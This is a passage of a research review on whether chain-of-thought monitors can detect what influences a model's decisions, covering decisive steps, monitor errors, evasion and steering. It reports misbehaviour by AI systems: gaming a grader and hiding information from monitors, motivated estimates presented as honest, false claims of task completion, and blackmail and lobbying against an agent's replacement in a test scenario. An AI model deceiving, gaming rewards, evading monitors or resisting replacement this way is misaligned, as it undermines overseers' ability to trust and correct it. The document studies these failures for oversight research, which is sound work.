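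Concentration does make monitoring easier when the bank compares many applicants. A reviewer could count how often the one decisive judgement goes against people from each postcode, and would soon notice a gap of 24 points. With the diffuse notes, the reviewer would have to track 41 judgements with a gap of five points each. Twenty sets of diffuse notes do contain the information, since they would raise the perfect monitor's ratio to about 60, but reviewers could use it only if they knew what to count.

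Real judgements are not independent, and the order in which a model makes them can reveal a bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that a bet depended on the estimate, with money going to a good cause on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause on the other. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, then moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying it was giving its honest best estimate.

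The first revision assumed slightly fewer giraffes, and the later ones assumed fewer spots per giraffe. Each change looked defensible on its own, but they all lowered the estimate, and the revisions stopped once it had passed the threshold. A monitor could miss this if it checked the sentences one at a time, but comparing the whole sequence with the threshold would give it good grounds for suspicion. The published excerpt from this run comes from a summary of Claude's reasoning, so the full text may contain more clues. A Qwen model given the same kind of bet wrote openly that it should aim for a number that helped the good cause.

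### Silent influence in reasoning the model needs

Many hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without reasoning, so the chain of thought may be a justification written after the fact. Bürger and colleagues therefore looked for silent influence on problems where the model needs its chain. They distinguish four levels of necessity, using the example of a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to find out which facts influenced the diagnosis. A forward pass is the computation that produces one token.

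| Level | Condition | If the fact is the patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chain may be unnecessary. | The model could name the diagnosis at once. |
| 1 | The model needs the chain to reach the answer. | It must convert laboratory values first, but can take age into account in one pass at the end. |
| 2 | The fact can't act separately from the chain. | Age biases the reasoning as the model works through the case. |
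| 3.m | The model needs at least *m* consecutive passes devoted mainly to the fact. | It has to work through what the age implies. |

Their monitorability score compares how often a fact must have mattered with how often the chain shows it being used. If the model gives the correct diagnosis at rate $p_1$ with the fact in the prompt and $p_0$ without it, then at least $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ of the correct responses depended on the fact. This is the same bound that attributed three quarters of the bank's refusals to the postcode. If $\pi$ is the share of correct responses whose chain uses the fact in an inference, the score is

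$$M=\min(1,\ \pi/R).$$

For example, if a fact mattered in at least 24% of correct responses and the chain used it in 6%, the score would be 0.25. Just repeating the fact from the prompt doesn't count as using it. To reach Level 1, the model must also have less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain.

The clearest failures came from a set of thyroid cases with ten possible diagnoses and 22 facts about each patient. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses that needed a chain. At least 24% of these responses were influenced by a statement about whether there was a query over the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The chains almost never used either fact, and both facts scored close to zero. In the example prompts, the thyroxine statement is only that there is no such query, so a doctor reading the chain would have little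 reason to wonder about it. Sex and age also had low scores in a second medical dataset with 48 possible diagnoses.

To test for Level 2, Bürger and colleagues checked whether the two facts could affect the answer at the last moment. In chains written without the fact, they found the earliest point at which the forced answer had settled. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the chain and the model's internal record of it frozen, and measured how far the forced answer moved. This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence seems to pass through the writing of the chain. The test may understate the direct effect, though, because a new fact has little room to change an answer that has already settled. It also covered only 13 and 14 patient cases.

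This is the strongest support so far for the view that diffuse influence is hard to monitor. It removes the usual objection that the model didn't need its chain, and it shows across thousands of chains per case that the facts mattered. But it doesn't establish that the influence was diffuse, since Level 2 also covers a fact that acts in one or two isolated passes. Bürger and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Sex might bias many steps slightly, the model might reason about it without writing anything down, or the model might silently apply a different normal range for men and women when it reads a laboratory value.

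In that last case, the influence would be in one decisive sentence, such as "The TSH is too high", which doesn't reveal where the cut-off came from. When Bürger and colleagues forced early answers, the average chance of a correct diagnosis rose steadily over the chain, but in individual chains it mostly jumped. A diffuse bias is still possible, since many small influences could make a later jump more likely. A chain can therefore look concentrated when a tester tracks its answer, even if the fact behind the answer influenced the reasoning throughout.

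The experiments also covered only four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and only harmless facts. A model planning sabotage may have to think about it at length, whereas it can take a patient's sex into account without much thought. The scoring also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that listed every fact as important would get a perfect score.

### Influences that need many steps of their own

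Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitors will succeed at Level 3.m once *m* is large enough. A property that needs many consecutive passes of its own has to use the chain of thought as working memory, so it should leave a trace in the text, unless training has taught the model to hide its reasoning or write illegibly. They didn't test this. They think earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, in which monitors caught nearly everything, were probably at this level, but nobody measured the level in those experiments.

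The closest evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, in which Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models the same irrelevant detail in two forms. In the implicit form, the prompt mentioned the detail in passing, for example that one airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. In the explicit form, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide doing so. They told a monitor based on GPT-5 which detail to look for and gave it the chains of thought in which the model's behaviour had changed.

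| Task | Detected in the explicit form | Detected in the implicit form |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% |

An instruction to hide something gives the model an extra task, which the models often wrote about, but a passing remark does not. On the everyday choices, an innocent-looking system prompt that told the model to focus on practical factors cut implicit detection from 16% to 5%, although the models changed their choices nearly as often. If a bank told its model to ignore irrelevant details, the model's notes might therefore stop mentioning the postcode even though it still had most of its effect on the model's decisions.

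Duzan and Cooper Stickland didn't measure where in the chain the details affected the reasoning, so the influences they call "implicit" may not have been spread over many steps. The results for software libraries show that an implicit influence can be easy to catch when the model discusses it openly.

They then made the passing detail harder to use by splitting it into links scattered through the prompt. For example, they replaced a statement that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws with the facts that one company operated the airline and used a contractor for ground handling, and that this contractor had been fined for withholding overtime pay. The model had to connect these facts before they could affect its choice. On the everyday choices that allowed this change, detection rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok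 3 Mini.

This fits the hypothesis about Level 3.m, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed choices, and the study didn't measure how many consecutive passes the models devoted to the detail. Most of the models had to write when there were six links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until there were 15. If stronger models can connect more facts without writing, an influence will have to be more complicated before it shows up in their reasoning.

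## What monitors detect and whether decisive steps help them

The bank's monitor may miss a postcode's influence because the notes contain no sign of it, or because the monitor fails to detect signs that are there. Concentrating the reasoning in a few steps might make those signs easier to find, but it can't add information that the notes leave out.

### Where a monitor's errors come from

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate these problems mathematically. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the bank's letter is misleading. They compare two ideal monitors that know exactly how the model behaves, one of which reads only the prompt while the other also reads the chain. The gain in accuracy from reading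 the chain, $\delta$, satisfies

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

The mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ measures how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who knows the prompt. If it is zero, even an ideal monitor gains nothing from the chain.

Anwar and colleagues assume that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. What the chain reveals about the property is then what it reveals about the output, minus whatever concerns other features of the output:

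$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=I(O;Z\mid X)-I(O;Z\mid X,Y).$$

A chain must carry information about the output to help the monitor, but that isn't enough. If the bank's notes plan only the length and layout of the letter, the monitor can learn a good deal about the letter from them, but perhaps nothing about whether it is misleading. The argument from necessity has the same limit, because a chain that the model needs must carry information about the output, but not necessarily about the property that worries the bank.

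Real monitors make further errors, which Anwar and colleagues divide into an information gap and an elicitation error. The information gap is the difference between what the monitor expects the model to do, given the chain, and what the model tends to do. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the technical paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, gives the example of a faithful chain in French and a monitor that can't read French. The elicitation error is how badly the monitor would judge the property even if it knew the output, for instance because it can't recognize a misleading letter. Together, the two reduce accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is their sum. A copy of the monitored model would have no information gap, but it might make the same mistakes as the model about what counts as misleading.

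Concentrating reasoning in a few decisive steps does little to help an ideal monitor. In the earlier example of 41 judgements about an applicant, suppose that half of all applicants have a poor postcode and the monitor can't see addresses. An ideal monitor could correctly tell from the notes whether an applicant has a poor postcode about 63% of the time if the postcode slightly affects every judgement, and 62% of the time if it affects only one decisive judgement. But a reviewer can reach that accuracy much more easily when there is only one judgement to check.

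A decisive step could therefore narrow the information gap by making the model's decision easier to read. It can't reduce the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be larger than the information gap for current models, because they define that error using only the prompt and the output. But one of their examples of elicitation error is a monitor that falls for a misleading rationalization, which would be in the chain of thought. A short, clear decision might distract a monitor less, unless the rationalization is the decisive step.

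Researchers found that information disappeared from a model's chain of thought even when nobody rewarded the model for hiding it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a grader that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The model learned to write working that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then answer with a negative number. A monitor that read the chains became much less accurate.

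The same happened when they trained a related model to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and rewarded any translation that compiled. An AI judge gave the resulting chains of thought 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.98 for coverage, so a reviewer could read every sentence and still not learn how the model had produced its output.

### The gain from knowing where to look

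When the notes do state a forbidden reason, the monitor still has to find it. Suppose the bank's notes have 40 sentences, and a monitor that judges one sentence at a time recognizes the forbidden reason 70% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sentences. If the reason appears once and the monitor is told which sentence to read, it catches 70% of the bad notes. If the reason appears three times and the monitor's errors are independent, it catches $1-0.3^3$, or 97%, of them. But if the monitor judges all 40 sentences, it also flags $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33%, of innocent notes.

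Guan and colleagues combine both kinds of error in a score they call g-mean², which is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it passes. A perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

| Where the reason appears | When the monitor flags the notes | Bad notes flagged | Innocent notes flagged | g-mean² |
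|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, known to the monitor | That sentence looks bad | 70% | 1% | 0.69 |
| One sentence, position unknown | Any of the 40 looks bad | 80% | 33% | 0.53 |
| Three sentences, positions unknown | Any of the 40 looks bad | 98% | 33% | 0.66 |
| Three sentences, positions unknown | At least two of the 40 look bad | 84% | 6% | 0.79 |

(The monitor flags slightly more bad notes when it reads all 40 sentences, because it sometimes raises a false alarm about an innocent sentence in them.)

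In this example, a decisive step helps the monitor a great deal if the step's location is known. If the monitor has to search for it, the single mention gives the worst score in the table. Repetition gives the best score when the monitor requires two flags, because innocent notes rarely produce two false alarms.

In practice, though, a monitor's errors are seldom independent. A monitor that doesn't recognize "established neighbourhood" as a reference to the postcode will probably miss it all three times, so repetition won't help. Diffuse influence would be even harder for it to detect, because no sentence would contain a forbidden reason.

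### Whether monitors can find the step that matters

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that read a whole solution with monitors that read it one step at a time. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and AI models labelled the first false step, if any, in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models, including one of the three that wrote the solutions, acted as monitors. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

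| Average over eight monitors | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38% | 42% |
| First false step identified exactly | 26% | 20% |

The stepwise monitors flagged a solution if any of its steps seemed wrong. As in the bank's example, false alarms can build up under this rule, and they did for the weaker monitors. One DeepSeek model flagged about 82% of the sound solutions, while Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged only 3%. The stepwise monitors also missed more faults, although a rule that flags on any alarm should miss fewer. They may have needed the later steps, which were hidden from them, to notice that an earlier one was wrong. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the two conditions differ in several ways. The comparison also doesn't test a monitor that reads the whole chain and then re-examines one decisive step,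 which is how a reviewer would probably want to use concentrated reasoning.

Even when given the whole solution, the monitors identified the first false step in only about a quarter of the faulty solutions. People also find this hard. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in.

The first false step isn't necessarily a decisive one. In 24 solutions, the model reached the right answer despite an error. In 22 of these, the error was harmless, for example because the model repaired it later or it was in a side remark. Only the other two had a real failure in the argument for the answer. Monitors that didn't know the correct answer flagged those two 88% of the time on average, compared with 45% to 57% for the other kinds of error. This might mean errors are easier to notice in steps that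 matter, but two solutions are far too few to tell.

The monitors also relied heavily on the final answer. When Yeadon and colleagues gave them the correct answer, balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. The monitors passed more of the sound solutions, but on average they caught more faults only when the solution's final answer was wrong. A rule that only compared the solution's final answer with the correct one would have scored 0.888.

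The researchers then took solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told seven of the monitors that the answer was correct. The monitors passed 55% of the solutions in which they had previously found the exact false step. When the researchers contradicted the correct answers of sound solutions, the monitors flagged many of these solutions, and in 83% of the new flags they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. A monitor that names a decisive error may therefore have started from the conclusion and picked a step to fit it.

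Sometimes the text contains a clue that a language model doesn't pick up. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tests of what can be learned from a chain beyond reading it. In one, the monitor had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every excerpt ended just before Qwen stated an answer, and the researchers had Qwen continue each one 50 times to see whether it reliably stopped or carried on. It is hard to tell from reading an excerpt whether Qwen will stop. In one chain, for example, it checked the same answer 13 times without changing it.

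Half of the excerpts were followed by a stop, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted one for 67% to 100% of them, depending on how the researchers set it up. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did far better, as did one that used only word frequencies in the text. The word-frequency result suggests that the information was in the chain and that GPT-5.2 misread it, which Anwar and colleagues would count as an information gap. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since they learned from many labelled examples. Still, a monitor that can't distinguish the last check from earlier ones will struggle to identify when a model has settled on an answer.

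Simple classifiers beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tests, but GPT-5.2 sometimes did better. It scored 0.77 on g-mean², ahead of every classifier, when deciding whether a professor's hint had influenced an answer. Without worked examples, however, its score fell to 0.46 on an unfamiliar set of questions about everyday physics, where the best classifier scored 0.67.

In a similar test about deferring to a user's opinion, a rule based only on the model's uncertainty between answers did about as well as the best methods. A monitor may therefore pass such a test by detecting that uncertainty, without finding the step where the user's opinion decided the answer.

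### When the monitor reads the right step and misjudges it

Locating the decisive sentence doesn't help a monitor that can't judge whether that sentence is true. Li and colleagues' study of security holes found some causal evidence that the stated reasoning mattered. Yet for all three models tested, the jury of AI judges did worse than a rule that always gave the most common grade. The judges had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, but they graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

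An expert who had the same material agreed fairly well with the original human grades. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two humans was 0.56, while the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required the judges to quote evidence from the code for each condition required for a security hole. This directs judges to the steps that the conclusion depends on, much as concentrated reasoning would. Under this rule, the jury graded almost no analysis as correct, so closer attention to the important steps replaced one kind of error with another.

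In their other study, the monitor correctly sorted every case of deference to a professor, although the researchers never found a compact internal mechanism. The final answer was enough to sort the cases, so the study doesn't show whether the monitor used a decisive sentence. Such a sentence was often available, since 73% of the chains the researchers checked mentioned the professor as a consideration. Together, the two studies suggest that a monitor's success can depend more on how difficult the judgement is than on how neatly researchers can locate the cause inside the model.

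### Longer chains and denser chains

Guan and colleagues varied models' reasoning effort across a broad set of evaluations and found that monitors generally did better, as measured by g-mean², when chains were longer. This suggests that important sentences don't easily get lost in long chains. Monitors that saw only the chain also did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, although it used more computing power overall.

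Guan and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that shorter reasoning is easier to oversee, but it is weaker evidence about concentration. A longer chain might repeat a reason several times, which would make it more redundant. Or it might spell out a decisive inference that the model would otherwise have made silently, which would make the written reasoning more concentrated. They didn't measure the influence of individual steps, so either explanation could be right.

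Another of their experiments separates the amount of information in a chain from its density. They rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for writing chains that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell a lot, mostly because the chains became much shorter. Monitorability per token rose at first, so the remaining text was denser in useful information, but monitors still detected less overall. Later the model began to write single filler words such as "Weasel", and monitorability per token fell too.

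A developer can also get a clear statement without changing the original reasoning. OpenAI reports that monitors improved when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint, and showed the monitor the model's reasoning in response. Showing only the follow-up answer helped less. For the bank, this could be an easy substitute for a decisive step, since the new text directly addresses the property being monitored. However, the new text would not influence the original decision and could misdescribe it.

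Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a disadvantage to letting a model write more during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with three different limits on output length and measured its average g-mean² on four kinds of task.

| Maximum response length in training | Average g-mean² |
|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.34 |
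| 8,192 tokens | 0.29 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the higher limits encouraged diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to the idea that concentration helps, but this is an interpretation, since they didn't measure how influence was distributed in the chains. The result comes from one small model, and most of the decline was on mathematics and programming. On general questions, the average fell only from 0.27 to 0.26.

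The two findings on length are compatible because Guan and colleagues asked already trained models to reason for longer, while Xiong and colleagues loosened the length limit during training. Longer reasoning gives a trained model more room to write down what it is considering, but training under a looser limit may teach a model to ramble.

### Reinforcement learning, entropy and attention

According to earlier reports, monitorability improves during reinforcement learning even though nobody rewards it. Xiong and colleagues tested this on the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. The improvement depended heavily on the training data. Over the first 300 training steps, average g-mean² rose by as much as 0.17 with tasks that required following precise instructions, but by only 0.06 with science questions. Later gains were smaller, and with mathematics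 the score fell slightly. Better task performance didn't reliably come with better monitorability.

When the researchers trained the DeepSeek model on problems it usually got wrong, its average monitorability score was 0.21, compared with 0.39 when they trained it on easy problems. Models were also less monitorable on harder test questions, including larger logic puzzles. These results don't fit well with the view that hard tasks force the important reasoning into the text. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model may follow a hint without saying so when it can't work out the answer itself.

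They then looked for model features that correlated with monitorability. One was low entropy, meaning the model's next words were more predictable. On a set of medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability across versions of the DeepSeek model was about −0.82, though it was weaker on some other tasks.

Low entropy is different from concentrated reasoning. The bank's model could be very predictable and still spread its reasoning out, if it always writes the same twenty small remarks about a given applicant. Low entropy can also make decisive steps harder to find by resampling. If the model would almost always have written the sentence about the default, its chance of refusing is already high just before that sentence, so writing it barely changes that chance.

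Monitorability also tended to be higher when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. The opposite would seem more likely if monitorability came from a few written steps that controlled the answer. But attention is only a rough guide to influence, and the tests may explain the pattern. Most put a hint in the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect its effect, so a model that keeps referring to the prompt will look more monitorable. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a false sense of security if the reasoning is a rationalization.

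To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and tested whether the model's answer changed with it. Versions of Qwen3-4B that scored well on g-mean² usually did well on this test too. The two measures agreed less consistently for the DeepSeek model outside mathematics. This is some evidence that the written conclusion controls the answer in the more monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B. But because they changed only the end of the chain, the test doesn't show whether the conclusion came from one earlier step or many.

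### Computation spread across the text

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, instead of writing one token after another. Researchers can therefore use it to study monitoring when a model doesn't compute its text in order. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared it with the corresponding Gemma 4 model on OpenAI's evaluations. The two models were about equally monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought.

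The order of the final text can be misleading in such a model. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and had to give the answer before the reasoning. It first put 9, then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. A reviewer who saw only the finished text could not tell that the later numbers depended on the 3.

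These examples suggest that a monitor can do well even when the computation doesn't follow the order of the text, but they don't show that it can cope with diffuse influence. The chains in the evaluations usually needed several blocks, which the model writes in order, so much of the reasoning was still sequential. Engels and colleagues also had no usable results from evaluations for misbehaviour such as false claims of success, because DiffusionGemma didn't misbehave on the one available dataset.

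### Behaviour that needs little reasoning

Some misbehaviour leaves no decisive step to read because the model hardly has to think about it. In one of Guan and colleagues' evaluations, all the model's tools fail, and it can either admit this or claim to have finished the task. They found real cases here that a monitor couldn't have caught from the chain of thought, whereas the few misses in their other misbehaviour tests seemed to come from wrong labels. Falsely claiming to have finished a task takes no planning, so the model has little reason to write about it. OpenAI also found very low monitorability on a test of whether models side with the user when judging personal disputes, where a small shift in sympathy may be enough to change the verdict.

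Newer models may be able to evade monitors in more situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, most of which instructed them to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also lists a decline in monitorability relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially harm monitorability, but they studied two training runs of older models, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

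Researchers can't tell from a missed detection alone whether the model's reason was absent from the text, spread through it or stated in one sentence that the monitor misread. To find out, they would have to measure each step's influence in the same chains that the monitors read.

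## Editing and steering a model at its decisive steps

Once the bank has found the sentence that leads its model to refuse a loan, it will probably want to change the outcome. It can edit the written reasoning, edit the network that produces that reasoning, or steer the model while it is working.

| Intervention | What the bank changes | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the reasoning | A sentence in the notes, after which the model continues | The bank replaces a false remark about a default. |
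| Editing the network | Activations during a run, or the weights permanently | The bank weakens an internal signal that leads to refusal. |
| Steering a run | Text or activations, at a moment chosen while the model works | A monitor adds a reminder just before the model decides. |

Steering is the hardest of these methods to apply at the right step. Resampling can identify a decisive step only after the model has finished, so to steer a run, the bank has to predict where that step will be.

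### Talking a model out of blackmail

Macar and colleagues tried to change models' decisions partway through the scenario in which Alex can blackmail Kyle, and in a related one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They made these insertions at the five positions in each chain of thought with the highest counterfactual importance.

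Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or copied them from another model's reasoning or a different chain by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they let the model continue from the chosen position many times and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, cutting the rate by up to 100% for some targets.

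The immediate effects were much more similar. In the blackmail chains, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in the next line or two 65% of the time, compared with 67% for on-policy sentences. But the new plan wasn't always better. In one chain, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" while the model was thinking about Kyle's passcode, and the model moved on to using Kyle's affair against him.

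In another chain, the model was speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. After the on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative", the model turned to emailing the board about the risks of replacing Alex. On-policy sentences may work better partly because they are more relevant, since this one responds to a specific idea and the handwritten one could go almost anywhere. Being likely isn't enough, because an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities also failed to write sentences that worked as well.

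Position seems to have mattered less than whether a sentence was on-policy. When Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment at random positions, on-policy sentences again had large effects and off-policy sentences had small ones. This counts against the idea that edits are much more effective at decisive positions.

However, the researchers used the random positions to check the comparison between the two kinds of sentence, and they describe the results only as qualitatively similar. The five chosen positions may also not have been very decisive. Counterfactual importance was fairly even across types of sentence in these chains, and the five highest of many noisy estimates will include some that are high by chance. A stronger test would use chains with one large, well-measured jump.

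Mathematics was a partial exception. Handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in mathematics 65% of the time, compared with 55% for on-policy sentences, although on-policy sentences had a slightly larger average effect on the text that followed. A remark such as "check that sum" makes sense in almost any calculation, so it may matter less whether the model or a person wrote it.

### Repeating a reminder throughout the reasoning

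Later experiments with three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, seem to contradict these results. The researchers inserted fixed steering sentences at random points, on average once every tenth of the chain. This worked better than waiting for a suspicious phrase and replacing it in most of the five settings they tested, which included blackmail. On-policy resampling didn't help in any of the five settings.

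Macar and colleagues used resampling to select new sentences that expressed doubt or another intended meaning. In the later experiments, the model only had to rewrite a passage until certain words, such as "leverage", were gone. It could then describe the same plan in other words, much as removed ideas tend to return in tests of resilience. Removing a phrase is a much weaker intervention than adding a good objection, even if the model writes all the text itself.

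The off-policy sentences also differed. Macar and colleagues mostly used mild, general remarks, while the later experiments repeated direct statements of what the model should conclude. If the model reasons past one statement, another appears a few paragraphs later.

Repetition has the advantage that a bank can steer its model without finding the decisive step. Replacing phrases was competitive only for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its scoring. The phrases in that setting, such as "cheat" and the name of a file of expected answers, may have been better signs of what the model was about to do, so knowing where to edit may help when the signs are reliable. In the harmful-request setting, most of the failures the researchers examined came from missed phrases, not from the model ignoring an edit.

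### How models recover from inserted reasoning

A model can undo an edit without detecting it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open-weight models. The researchers modified half of the chains and warned the models that this might have happened. Detection accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three benchmarks, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

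When told that someone had inserted a step, the models identified an irrelevant one 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. They located a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10% of cases. They did no better with their own chains than with those of other models, so they were probably detecting odd reasoning rather than recognizing their own style. Models detecting tampering is therefore unlikely to be the main reason off-policy edits fail. A model can also disregard an unhelpful sentence, or reduce its attention to a wrong digit, as in the addition experiments by Kang and colleagues.

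von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured recovery directly. They took problems that all nine of their models could solve, cut each chain at one of five points, and changed the last step before the cut. The changes included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about another topic. Each model then continued its own chain eight times.

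The models nearly always reached the right answer in a majority of the eight continuations. They did worse if they were smaller or if the researchers had changed their chains early. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning. A single correction that a bank's reviewer inserted into notes like these probably wouldn't last if the model disagreed with it.

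Doubt seems to help the models recover. Normally, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one case, a model wrote "Wait, hold on" after a passage about the American Civil War and went back to the problem it was solving about a two-digit number.

The edit that most consistently lowered accuracy was a paraphrase of everything up to the cut, which kept the meaning and introduced no error. It halved the share of sentences expressing doubt, to about 7%, and the models continued in the more assured style. When the paraphrase came early, most of them wrote chains about 60% shorter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this edit rewrote the whole opening and the others changed one step. Still, a slight change of tone across many sentences did more damage than one false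 statement, which would be surprising if a single decisive step were always the best place to intervene.

These problems were within every model's ability, and Jia and Mu's experiments suggest that planted errors do more harm when a task is hard for the model. Recovery can also take much more reasoning. Wikipedia text more than tripled the length of the chains on average, although two of the nine models account for much of that increase.

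Larger distractions are harder to recover from. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted the first fifth of a model's reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their models normally solved, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, compared with 59.1% on programming problems.

Strong models were not reliably better at recovering from inserted text. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores of the 15 models but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%. Evaluators therefore have to measure robustness to inserted text separately from ability.

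The distraction did the most harm at the start of the chain, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's first paragraph, which usually restates the problem, recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Restating a question adds no information, and resampling would probably give it a low influence score in an undisturbed chain. It matters only when something later could distract the model, so a step can be valuable as protection without being decisive in a normal run.

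Li and Goyal also tested whether models could use good reasoning given to them. For problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, they gave it the opening of a stronger model's correct solution. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all the tested models, none solved more than 9.2%. On their own sets of hard problems, the models solved 26.7% on average, but 18.6% of the openings already contained the answer. Some models rejected the correct answer in the opening and reached a wrong one.

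### Correcting a small share of the tokens

A stronger model can help much more if it keeps intervening. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen and colleagues let a small base model write solutions to mathematics problems and compared its predictions at every token with those of a stronger reasoning model. Where the predictions differed sharply, the stronger model wrote one token and the base model then continued.

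The disagreement was very uneven, with a Gini coefficient of 0.936. It peaked about 5% of the way through a solution and fell to near its usual level after 20%. Planning-related words made up 1.9% of the tokens the researchers could classify, but 33.3% of those the stronger model replaced.

These are the average results over six benchmarks for a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and a helper with 8 billion:

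| Who writes the solution | Tokens from the helper | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Helper takes over at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Helper writes the opening | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Helper takes over at sharp disagreements | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Helper takes over at sharp disagreements | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
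| Small reasoning model alone | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Helper alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

With 13% of its tokens replaced, the small base model did better than a model of the same size trained to reason. In a sample of 400 problems, the replacements turned 152 wrong answers into right ones and only three right answers into wrong ones.

In one example, the small model misread a question about goals in a football match, gave three different wrong totals and began repeating itself. With help, it checked which goals an ambiguous clause referred to and reached the right total of 16. The helper supplied words such as "Wait" and "check", and the small model did most of the arithmetic.

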